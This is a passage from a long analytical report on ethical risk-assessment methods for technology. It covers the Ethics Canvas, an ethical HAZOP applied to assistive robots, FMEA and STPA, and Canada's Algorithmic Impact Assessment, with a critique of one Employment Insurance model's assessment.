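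It is also unclear whether the extra mitigations came from the risk assessment or simply from more thinking. People who review the same robot a second time will often notice something new, whichever tool they use. Because the canvas came first, the team could also build on it when they did the risk assessment. If they had started with BS 8611, the canvas might have seemed to add eight mitigations. A fairer test would have some teams complete the canvas twice, others do the risk assessment twice, and others use both in either order, with outside judges comparing the results.

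The results also depended on who the assessors were. One of the six, Alan Winfield, had already applied BS 8611 to RoboTed and Purrble, and a hospital's own staff might get less out of the standard without that experience. The team was also not independent of the robot's developer. McGinn was affiliated with Akara Robotics, the company behind Violet, and the assessment was an output of Akara's project. People who have built a robot know how it can fail, but they also have reasons to prefer mitigations that let them sell it.

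Relying on a single hospital is a particular limitation here, because even the two Irish hospitals in the 2021 study organised cleaning differently. Contract cleaners did most of it in the larger hospital, whereas radiographers did all of it in the smaller one. The same robot could threaten jobs in the first and relieve overworked staff in the second. The 49 impacts were therefore identified for one department, and an equally sound assessment of another could produce a quite different list. The study does show that a team can complete both methods on a real robot in a working hospital and produce specific proposals.

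Violet has since changed a good deal. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which covers the project up to April 2025, describes a commercial version for use in occupied rooms, with pilots in Europe, the US and Japan. This version monitors people's exposure to ultraviolet light in real time, and the team also developed a wearable sensor to do so. Both are welcome mitigations, though the report does not connect them with the ethical assessment.

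Akara also developed a thermal sensor to support the robot, then turned it into a separate product that shows hospitals how their rooms are being used and where they lose time. Anyone assessing the cleaning robot would have had little reason to consider this product. It records no video and processes its data on the device, but staff might reasonably ask whether managers will use it to see how fast they work. The hospital would need a new canvas for the product, with staff near the top of block 1.

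### Giving beginners more help

A group using the Ethics Canvas has to think of the kinds of harm itself. Hardebolle, Macko and colleagues argue in *Digital Ethics Canvas* (2023) that this is difficult for novice engineers, who may think of privacy but forget the environment. Their canvas has six "lenses" with questions under them. Beneficence covers the expected benefits, and the other five cover risks: non-maleficence (safety and security), privacy, fairness, sustainability (which includes working conditions) and empowerment (whether users understand the system and have real choices). For example, a group using the privacy lens has to work out what data the system collects and who can see it.

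Hardebolle and colleagues tried it with 26 master's students and 16 experts in ethics, engineering and education. On a scale from 1 ("useless") to 7 ("useful"), the students gave it an average of 5.84 and the experts 6.50. About five in eight students wanted access to it for other tasks. These results again show only what people thought of a canvas. The students averaged 74% on an exam question a week later, but that score is hard to interpret because we don't know how they would have done without it.

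A later version, the Ethics-by-Design Canvas, goes further towards combining the hospital's two steps on one sheet. It has five lenses (welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability), each with adjacent spaces for risks and mitigations. The group uses small icons to mark how likely a risk is, how large its impact would be and how well the mitigation would work. Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, tested it in a master's course where students spent ten weeks designing digital products, and 26 of the 32 students agreed to take part in the research.

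In a two-hour workshop, the students came up with 61 risks and 59 mitigations, or nearly one mitigation per risk. The hospital team had only eight mitigations for 60 entries. The layout probably contributed to this difference, since people tend to fill an empty space beside a problem. But the students' mitigations may not all be workable, and the hospital team may have been more selective.

Some students did change their designs. One group gave up a plan to connect users with each other and kept them anonymous instead. Another had intended to drop a feature that limited a chatbot to prepared answers, but kept it after realising that it reduced several risks. These changes are self-reported, but they are more informative than a rating of usefulness.

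Berney and colleagues also tested the students by having each one draw a diagram of the ethical risks of information systems at the start and end of the project, and scoring it out of 8. The average score rose from 2.35 (their table gives 2.53) to 4.38. At the start, 20 of the 26 students mentioned privacy and eight mentioned autonomy, but hardly any mentioned the other three lenses. By the end, each of the five lenses was mentioned by at least nine students.

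This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it can't show how much the canvas itself contributed. The students also had a four-hour session on ethical issues and ten weeks of project work, and Berney and colleagues describe no comparison group that took the course without the canvas. They accept that the scores reflect the whole learning experience. The scoring also rewarded students for naming a range of risk types, so a student who had memorised the five lenses would have done better. Remembering the word "fairness" is a start, but it doesn't show that a student can notice when a particular app is unfair to a particular group.

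### Stories for people who would rather skip it

All these studies involved students on a course, invited experts or people with an interest in the robot. A developer with a deadline may not want to fill in anything. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by studying this problem inside one technology organisation. ("RAI" is responsible AI.) The organisation already had templates, training and a governance team, but data scientists largely ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation because they did not help with her immediate task. Another team filled in the forms afterwards, only to show clients it had complied.

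Nahar and colleagues concluded that a better form would not help much if people saw no reason to fill it in. They built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about harm from the developer's own kind of product. The stories have to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one of them, a company's maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one employee who depends on the lift complains, but the software has marked it as low priority. The lift finally breaks down and traps him for hours.

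The researchers then ran a controlled study with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in AI ethics. Some saw these stories, while others saw the plainer ones a language model writes when simply asked for examples of harm. Those who saw the more striking stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms, and found five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories.

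This is stronger evidence than any of the canvas studies provide, because both groups had stories and only the kind of story differed. It does not show that stories work better than a canvas, because nobody in the study used one. A longer list is also not necessarily better, and the researchers measured time and the variety of harms rather than whether any product became safer.

The stories may also distort a team's risk ratings. They are deliberately severe and surprising, which prompts people to look for harm but makes the stories a poor guide to how likely it is. A developer who has just read about the man in the lift might rate a freak accident above a duller problem that affects users every day. It would be safer to use the stories when listing hazards and put them away before rating those hazards.

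## Assistive robots: finding ethical hazards with guide words

HAZOP is an engineering technique that uses prompts called "guide words" to make developers go through a product part by part. Striking stories can get developers thinking about harm, but they don't require this kind of systematic review. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, and several colleagues tried out their ethical version of HAZOP on assistive robots, which help people with everyday tasks.

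### How HAZOP works

HAZOP grew out of work at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1963, three people there studied the design of a new phenol plant three days a week for four months, and ended up asking what would happen if each part of the process departed from the plan.

The current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A trained leader guides a team of specialists, who divide the design into parts and state each part's design intent, or how the designer wants it to behave. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each part. For a pipe that should carry cooling water to a reactor, "no" gives "no flow", "less" gives "low flow" and "reverse" gives "reverse flow". The team works out the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. Team members may suggest remedies, but their main job is to find problems.

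The procedure is deliberately mechanical. An engineer who feels sure that water could never run backwards still has to consider it, because "reverse" is on the list. Reviewing a medium-sized chemical plant with about 1,200 pieces of equipment takes around 40 meetings.

A team that used HAZOP unchanged on a pill robot would miss most of its ethical hazards. IEC defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, assets or the environment, so a humiliating reminder would not count as harm. The team would also be looking for departures from the designer's intent, so it could miss humiliation caused by a robot working as intended.

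### Measuring from what the user expects

In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest version of their ethical HAZOP, or EHAZOP. The main change is that the team looks for differences between what the robot does and what the user expects. Suppose the robot gives a medication reminder at eight o'clock, as the designer intended, but the resident takes her pill with breakfast at seven and expects the reminder then. A HAZOP team would find no deviation, but an EHAZOP team would call the reminder late. Menon and Rainer (2025) justify this in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* by arguing that perceptions can themselves do harm. For example, people who believe that a system is biased against them may suffer even if it isn't.

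The team applies eight guide words to the robot's functions, physical design and level of autonomy. The table below covers the medication reminder, with illustrative examples that do not come from the workshops.

| Guide word | How the reminder differs from what the resident expects | Possible ethical harm |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | The robot repeats it every two minutes | She takes a pill she had decided to skip, just to silence the robot |
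| LESS | The robot beeps once instead of speaking | She misses it and blames her memory |
| EARLY | The robot speaks while her dinner guests are still at the table | The guests learn about her illness |
| LATE | The robot speaks an hour after she has taken the pill | She begins to doubt that she took it |
| OPPOSITE | The robot tells her not to take the pill | She doesn't know whether to trust the robot or her doctor |
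| DIFFERENT | The robot uses a recording of her daughter's voice | She thinks her daughter is watching |
| IN ADDITION | The robot also films her swallowing the pill | It records her without her consent |
| NEVER | The robot stays silent all day | She has stopped keeping track herself and feels helpless |

A safety engineer would also worry about the late reminder, because the resident might take a second dose. The ethical harm can occur even if she doesn't, because each late reminder may make her trust her memory a little less, even though she remembered correctly.

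Teams can also apply the guide words "more" and "less" to the robot's autonomy. If the robot has more autonomy than the resident expects, it might call a nurse without asking her. Less autonomy can also be a hazard, because a person in a call centre could be operating the robot and see her getting dressed when she thinks she is alone with a machine.

The list of guide words varies between sources. Menon and Rainer's list has AS WELL AS and REVERSE in place of IN ADDITION and DIFFERENT. It defines REVERSE as the opposite of "the writer's assumed intent", a phrase evidently left over from a related technique for improving fiction. Stories and Computing, the website of co-author Austen Rainer, lists ten words, including NOT ENOUGH and TOO MUCH. These differences matter little if teams only use the words to start a conversation, but they make it harder to compare two teams' results or to argue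 that a team has covered everything.

In the related technique, CHAZOP (creative HAZOP), participants apply guide words to the plot, characters and other elements of a text. They might ask, for example, what would change if the reader met a character earlier. Menon and colleagues want development teams to use CHAZOP to write clear descriptions and stories about a robot, so that people without technical training can take part in EHAZOP. So far they have tried CHAZOP with fiction writers in Belfast, who worked on their own stories. They have not yet run CHAZOP and EHAZOP one after the other.

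### Two workshops

Menon and colleagues tested EHAZOP in two workshops. Five university researchers, with backgrounds ranging from architecture to robotics, attended the first in a house at the University of Hertfordshire where a humanoid robot called ARI is installed. The second was a half-day workshop at a girls' school in Hatfield, where thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 worked with Pepper, a smaller humanoid that was easier to bring into a classroom.

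Both groups considered the same three functions:

- At a set time, the robot reminds the user to take their medication.
- The robot judges from the user's activity and expression that they are lonely, and offers to set up a video call with a relative.
- When the user has not moved for a while, the robot suggests stretching exercises, watches and gives feedback.

The combined results fill 16 rows of a table, six of which apply to all three functions. In these rows, the robot's monitoring invades the user's privacy, and the user may never have agreed to it or may have forgotten agreeing. The user may also come to see the robot as an authority, feel intimidated by it, stop trusting it, or believe it is keeping watch when it is not. The only hazard specific to the medication reminder is that a user who relies on it may start trusting the robot with wider medical matters.

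The other nine rows concern the video calls and the exercises. For example, people who let the robot tell them when to stretch may lose the ability to notice when their bodies need to stretch. A robot that checks people's faces for signs of loneliness may make them feel that something is wrong with their expressions.

Menon and colleagues say three of the hazards are missing from BS 8611's list. *Erosion of confidence* means the robot's prompts make users doubt their own feelings. If the robot keeps telling someone who is content to be alone that she seems lonely, she might come to believe it. *Lack of associative control* means the robot changes how the user thinks of an activity. If it suggests calling her family only when she seems unhappy, she may come to think of talking to them as a treatment. *Cultural flattening* means users lose touch with their own culture because the robot's prompts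 reflect a different one. A person who values stillness might start to think she ought to be exercising.

Erosion of confidence is a particularly useful finding because it could happen with a robot that is polite, secure and working as designed. Menon and colleagues relate cultural flattening to a hazard already in the standard, lack of respect for cultural diversity, so whether it counts as new depends on how broadly one reads that entry. All three hazards are still predictions, since neither workshop observed anyone living with a robot.

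Neither group had time to apply every guide word. Menon and Rainer attribute all the hazards they list from the researchers' workshop to just two words, MORE and OPPOSITE. Further studies could test whether the other six identify enough hazards to justify the time they take.

### How much did the guide words help?

Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% (at most nine people) thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. They named dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening. Their answers can't show what they would have missed, because people are poor judges of what they would have thought of in a discussion they never had. Privacy is an especially weak example because it is already on BS 8611's list.

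The pupils rated teamwork as a strength of the method at 97% and the structured questions at 85%. No share of thirteen people comes to 97%, so that figure is presumably an average score. The researchers in the first workshop also all found the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. A group might therefore do just as well by discussing the robot for half a day without guide words. Menon and Rainer would probably reply that the guide words made the discussion good, and they may be right. Running a second class with the same robot and the same amount of time, but no guide words, would have been an easy way to check.

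The pupils spotted the hazard about cultural diversity faster than the researchers did. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the groups' different demographics, but the groups also differed in size, setting and robot. Menon and colleagues present the workshops as a proof of concept and say they need longer ones with more varied participants.

The choice of participants matters more for EHAZOP than for most methods, because the analysis depends on what the user expects. Menon and colleagues argue that users of assistive robots are likely to be people whom technology has already marginalised, through age, frailty or disability, and that such people rarely get a say in its design. Yet the participants were academics and teenagers. When they asked whether a reminder would come later than the user expects, they mostly had to guess what an older person living alone would expect. Inviting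 some older people would easily fix this.

Even then, users' expectations would be an imperfect standard. A care home resident whose carers have always walked in without knocking may expect a robot to do the same. The robot would then take away her privacy without surprising her. Someone might still raise the problem in discussion, but the guide words would not lead the team to it.

### Harm to people who are not users

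All 16 rows of the workshop results describe something that happens to the user. They omit effects on other people, such as a relative who gets a video call at work every time the robot detects a sad face, or a care worker whose employer cuts her hours because the robot now gives the reminders.

A team could partly solve this by applying the guide words to other people's expectations. For example, it could ask whether the relative might get MORE calls than he expects. Menon and Rainer describe EHAZOP in terms of the expectations of stakeholders generally, but nearly all their guide words refer to what "the user" expects, and the workshops evidently followed the narrower wording.

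Harm to society is harder to find this way. Suppose a local council buys thousands of pill robots and then reduces home visits, leaving many older people with less human company. The council may have bought the robots in order to reduce visits, so nothing unexpected need have happened. To call the result harmful, a team needs a standard other than whether it was expected, such as a view about how much company people are owed.

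*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) uses fairness as that standard. Its method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, a safety technique used early in design. A team maps a process and examines each step, decision and person involved for ways unfairness could arise and spread to later steps. The team uses prompts instead of guide words, based on eight known causes of unfairness in software, such as unrepresentative training data and incomplete requirements. It then rates each hazard's impact and likelihood in words. An impact of "none" means people are treated differently on purpose and for a good reason.

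Broccia and colleagues applied this method to recruitment at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution, and found hazards in up to 27% of the elements of the process. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and most of the proposed mitigations appropriate, but warned that circumstances in their organisations might make the mitigations hard to carry out. Real hiring processes are a harder test than a single afternoon with a robot, and the method covers job applicants even if they never use the software. But the evidence is still staff opinion, and a team looking only for unfairness would have little reason to notice other hazards, such as loneliness.

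### Starting from failures or from losses

Two other safety techniques, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), differ from HAZOP mainly in where the team begins.

| Method | Starting point | A question about the pill robot |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The designer's intent | What if the reminder comes later than the design specifies? |
| EHAZOP | The user's expectations | What if it comes later than the resident expects? |
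| FMEA | Each function or step | How could the spoken reminder fail, and would anyone notice? |
| STPA | What stakeholders could lose | Whose decisions could cost the resident her privacy? |

In FMEA, the team lists a system's functions, or the steps in a process, and asks how each could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. This number has some of the same problems as a risk matrix. A leak of medical data that scores 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 6 for detection gets 108. A nagging reminder that scores 3, 9 and 4 also gets 108, although few people would call them equally urgent.

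In STPA, the team first asks what stakeholders value and could lose. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The pill robot's manufacturer decides what the robot records, the daughter chooses the settings, and the robot alerts the care worker. For each of these control actions, the team asks whether harm could follow if the action doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the team looks for causes. One might be a missing feedback loop, such as the resident having no way to tell the manufacturer that the alerts embarrass her. STPA does not involve estimating likelihoods, so it suits harms that nobody knows how to quantify.

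Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both techniques, unmodified, on software that generates images from text. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such software. The lead author then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product. Each technique took 10 to 12 hours per stage. Across the three stages, the analysis found 47 failure modes using FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions using STPA.

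Both techniques identified a hazard that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words. Many such words come from marginalised groups, so the software might not recognise words that artists from those groups use. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For instance, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them. FMEA revealed no similar problems at that stage because the analysis covered the filtering steps but not the people who decide on them.

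This comparison is suggestive, but the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the lists as illustrative. They checked their findings against published research, but this check can only confirm known hazards, not show whether the new ones are real.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) made STPA more explicitly ethical by counting loss of privacy, comfort, autonomy and creativity alongside injury and death. They applied it to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and the image software. They found that the sepsis system, which is supposed to advise doctors, in effect controls them if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms. A pill robot could likewise end up controlling its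 user if an insurer made cover depend on obeying it. Rismani and colleagues also tell teams to look for harm from updates and retraining, which can change a system after the team has finished its analysis.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who do this work at six technology companies. They had mixed first impressions of the two techniques after hearing each explained for about five minutes. They liked having a structure. Many already knew something like FMEA but noticed that it gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. They liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses, though some doubted that arrows between boxes could accurately represent social life. They also thought STPA would take more training and more coordination between teams. One product manager called both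 techniques "so far from where our engineering culture is at", because companies reward engineers for launching products.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that a team cannot use either FMEA or STPA to answer the question "is this a good technology for society?" Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Either technique might help a team make the software marginally safer, but someone who thinks no machine should classify people by gender would still object to it.

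## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: scoring a government system

In 2019 Canada's federal government made the Algorithmic Impact Assessment compulsory, whereas ethics canvases, EHAZOP workshops and the BS 8611 guidance are voluntary. Before a department uses software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a licence, it must complete the assessment, an online questionnaire, and publish the results. Each answer carries points, and the total places the system in one of four levels, which determines what else the department has to do.

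### Who fills it in, and when

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the assessment. (The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration.) The directive applies to any tool that makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision is one an official makes under legal powers that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests. The directive also covers software that only advises an officer, so a department can't avoid the assessment by leaving the final decision to a person. Systems still in testing are exempt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes,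 is not one of them.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, according to the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They complete it at the start of the design phase, to find out which requirements to plan for, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe what the team built. They publish the second set of answers on a government website, in English and French, and must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

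The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible unless the head of the department names someone else. None of the methods in the earlier sections assigns responsibility to a particular official.

### How the points add up

The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
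|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do and who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as social assistance or immigration | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
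| Data | Personal information, data sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 |

A system that scores up to 25% of the 169 points is in Level I ("little to no impact"). Level II ("moderate") runs from 26% to 50%, Level III ("high") from 51% to 75%, and Level IV ("very high") covers 76% and above.

Suppose a system gets the maximum score for impact because its effects are irreversible and perpetual and it does very serious damage to people's rights, health and income. If it scores zero in the other areas, it has 52 out of 169 points (31%), which puts it in Level II. Adding the maximum score for data brings it to 107 points (63%), which is only Level III. Level IV requires 129 points, so at least 22 have to come from the four remaining areas.

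This example is artificial, because a system that did so much damage would nearly always score points elsewhere, but it shows that severe harm alone can't trigger the closest scrutiny. Data questions also carry slightly more weight than impact questions. This has some merit, because it is easier to check whether a system uses personal information than to check a rating of its effect on dignity. But adding the scores lets a low data score offset a very high impact score, and the total, like a risk matrix, can rank two systems in the wrong order. The Secretariat could avoid the worst cases with a rule that any "very high" impact puts a system in at least Level III.

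Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points, and measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy account for the other 67. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has its raw risk score reduced by 15%. Below that threshold, the score stays the same.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to qualify for the deduction. A system with a raw score of 130, which is 77% of the maximum, stays at Level IV with 61 mitigation points. With 62, the deduction of 19.5 points lowers its score to 110.5, or about 65%, which is Level III. One extra "yes" about an audit trail could therefore lower the system's level. A system with all 169 risk points would still be at 85% after the deduction, and so in Level IV.

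A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other 67 mitigation points are more than enough. Consultation still counts for more than it did in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, where it was worth two points out of 46.

The scoring is at least open to inspection. The Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, a public copy of the questionnaire's source code, attaches a weight to each answer, so both outsiders and the department can look up how a "yes" affects the score. The front page of an earlier release, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, tells users that they can run the questionnaire as often as they need and that the government doesn't store their answers. A team could use this to see how a design change would affect its impact level, or to find out which doubtful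 answer to change to lower that level.

### What each level requires

The level matters because of the duties that come with it. These are the main ones in the directive's 2023 text:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
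| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human decision-maker | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks |
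| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government's analysis of different groups, called Gender-based Analysis Plus, covers gender and factors such as age, disability, language and income. Duties that apply at every level include testing for bias, monitoring results and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. A draft from the previous November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have extended the notice requirement to Level I systems and required an Assistant Deputy Minister to approve Level I and II systems. It would also have required departments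 to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software.

None of the four levels bans a system. Proposals at the highest level go to the Treasury Board, whose ministers decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. The questionnaire ranks systems and collects information for that decision, but it doesn't provide a method for weighing the benefits against the risk.

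### An employment insurance system, answer by answer

Canada's Employment Insurance programme pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit, and may find that the claimant is owed money, owes money, or neither. There have been about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

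Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to deal with the backlog and assessed it in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts whether recalculating an older claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, so officers can concentrate on the others.

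The answers earned 30 risk points:

- Two for the project, because without the system the department could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient manner.
- One for the decision, because it concerns social assistance.
- Nine for impact. Partial automation added two, and reversible and brief effects added one each. The department rated the effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point for each.
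- Eighteen for data. Using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems added four points each, and smaller items made up the rest.

The algorithm earned nothing, because the department said that it was neither secret nor difficult to explain.

This assessment probably used the earlier scale, which had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, which is Level I. The department earned 29 of 46 mitigation points, or 63%, too few for a deduction. At Level I, it did not have to get an expert review, notify claimants or analyze how the model might affect different groups. Three more points would have raised the score to 26%, and the department would have had to do all of these.

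Several of the department's answers are open to question. It said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had all lost work. It classed the system as partial automation, in which software supports an officer, but when the programme closes a case on the model's prediction, there may be no officer involved. It said the model was not difficult to explain, but said elsewhere that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. It also claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to other systems, which contradicts its earlier answer that the model connects to other IT systems. That point did not change the impact level.

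The written justifications are worse, because the assessment uses the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to explain why the effects would be brief, why rights would hardly suffer, and why equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would hardly suffer. It uses a shorter passage on the same theme to justify the ratings for both health and the environment. A smaller backlog is a benefit and may well help claimants whose cases need attention, but it is not a reason to think that a wrong prediction would do no harm.

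The department gives evidence only for the income rating. It reports that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims where the benefit would stay the same, and acknowledges that the worst outcome is that the programme closes the case of a claimant who is owed more. The figure could mean that 90% of the cases the model marks as "no change" really need none. Then 10,000 of every 100,000 closed cases are wrong, and some of those people are missing money. It could instead mean that the model finds 90% of the cases that need no change, in which case we can't tell from the figure how many others it closes by mistake. For example, if 60,000 of 100,000 cases need no change and the model correctly marks 54,000 of them, it could also have wrongly marked none of the other 40,000, or half of them.

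The department does have safeguards. Staff check a random selection of the cases in which the model predicts no change, and an officer recalculates the benefit if the claimant asks about the file. Claimants can also challenge a decision. But a claimant who doesn't know she is owed money has little reason to ask, and at Level I the department didn't have to tell her that it had used software to assess her case.

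### When nobody knows the answer

Teams often have to complete the first assessment before they know how a system will behave. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer.

This is sensible for questions about mitigation, because a team that isn't sure it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But on questions about risk, it gives an advantage to teams that know less. A team that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong refusal would last should apparently choose "brief", while a team that looked into it and found that they could last for years would get a higher score, and perhaps more duties.

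The instruction might make sense as a way to keep questions nobody can answer yet from raising early scores, since the department must repeat the assessment before launch. But departments use the first result to plan. A team that expects to be in Level I won't set aside time for an expert review, and will then have a strong incentive not to discover just before launch that it needs one. If teams had to choose the highest-scoring option until they knew the answer, they would have a reason to investigate early.

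Newer wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) deals with part of the problem. Departments can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represents their clients or contains biases that could lead to discrimination, but they must explain why. Readers can then see what a department doesn't know, which a low score would hide. The change would work better if "unsure" always earned as many points as the worst answer.

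### Do departments comply?

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had appeared, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that there were 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. More have followed, including one from August 2025 on facial recognition for passports, which is listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

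These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many systems should have had an assessment. Twenty-two in five years seems low for about 97 institutions, but many of those may make few decisions about individuals, or make them without software. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sought to increase and verify compliance, and proposed that departments submit a signed report.

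The government has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems. Its staff compiled it partly from the assessments, but also from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so it could in principle help outsiders find systems that have no assessment. They would still have to work out whether the directive applied to each one.

Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments had often done the early ones, and he thought technical staff with no background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped for the job. Departments don't have to work with his team, but he said those that do tend to produce better assessments. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know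 what standard their answers had to meet, but that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Publication has helped some of the people it was meant to help. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that he was surprised to find an analysis of gender and other factors published alongside the assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. He and his colleagues had asked for such analyses before, with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. A lawyer can use that information to advise a client or challenge a refusal. The information came from the accompanying analysis rather than the score, and Level I systems don't need such an analysis.

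Expert review is the main check on a department's own answers. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, had listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. The 2023 text therefore requires departments to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should first compare the department's answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they stop until the department has dealt with them. They then look at the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself. A reviewer should normally have at least five years' relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

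A reviewer using this guide would probably have caught the contradiction about the closed system, and might well have asked what the 90% meant. But reviews begin at Level II, so if a department's answers wrongly put its system in Level I, no reviewer has to check them. The review process therefore misses the errors that matter most. The Secretariat could close this gap with fairly little extra work by sending reviewers a random sample of Level I assessments, along with any that score within a few points of Level II.

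Reviewers could also be more independent. The department chooses them and may pay them, and the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. The department can reject a reviewer's recommendation if it gives a reason, and the guide encourages but does not require the department to publish its response.

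### What institutions do with a duty to assess

Andrew Selbst, the legal scholar who traced impact assessments back to environmental law, predicted in 2021 that organisations would bend assessment requirements to fit their existing priorities. He was writing mainly about companies. A regulator relies on a system's builders to cooperate, and a company's wish to make money and avoid being sued will influence what it looks for and records. The likely result is paperwork that satisfies the rule without changing the design.

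Government departments don't make a profit, but they face other pressures. The employment insurance team had a huge backlog and a model that was expected to reduce it. When asked about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, the team answered "No trade-offs". Its reuse of one paragraph to justify three ratings is the kind of compliance one would expect from Selbst's argument. This is only one assessment, though, and Kaye's interviews suggest that others are better.

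Selbst replies that the records are still worth having because outsiders can learn from them and regulators can use them to write better rules. Without the published form, nobody outside the department could have noticed the repeated paragraph or asked about the 10% of cases that the figure leaves unexplained. The form also shows that the department had not consulted outside groups, analysed different groups, or set up a way for users to give feedback.

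This reply depends on somebody reading the records and having the power to act on them. Immigration lawyers have reason to read about visa software because it affects their clients, but people on Employment Insurance are less likely to have a lawyer following the government's website. The 2023 text gives the Treasury Board broad power to respond to non-compliance with any measure that it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows. But a department that has filled in every box, however badly, can argue that it has complied.

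### When points stand in for harm

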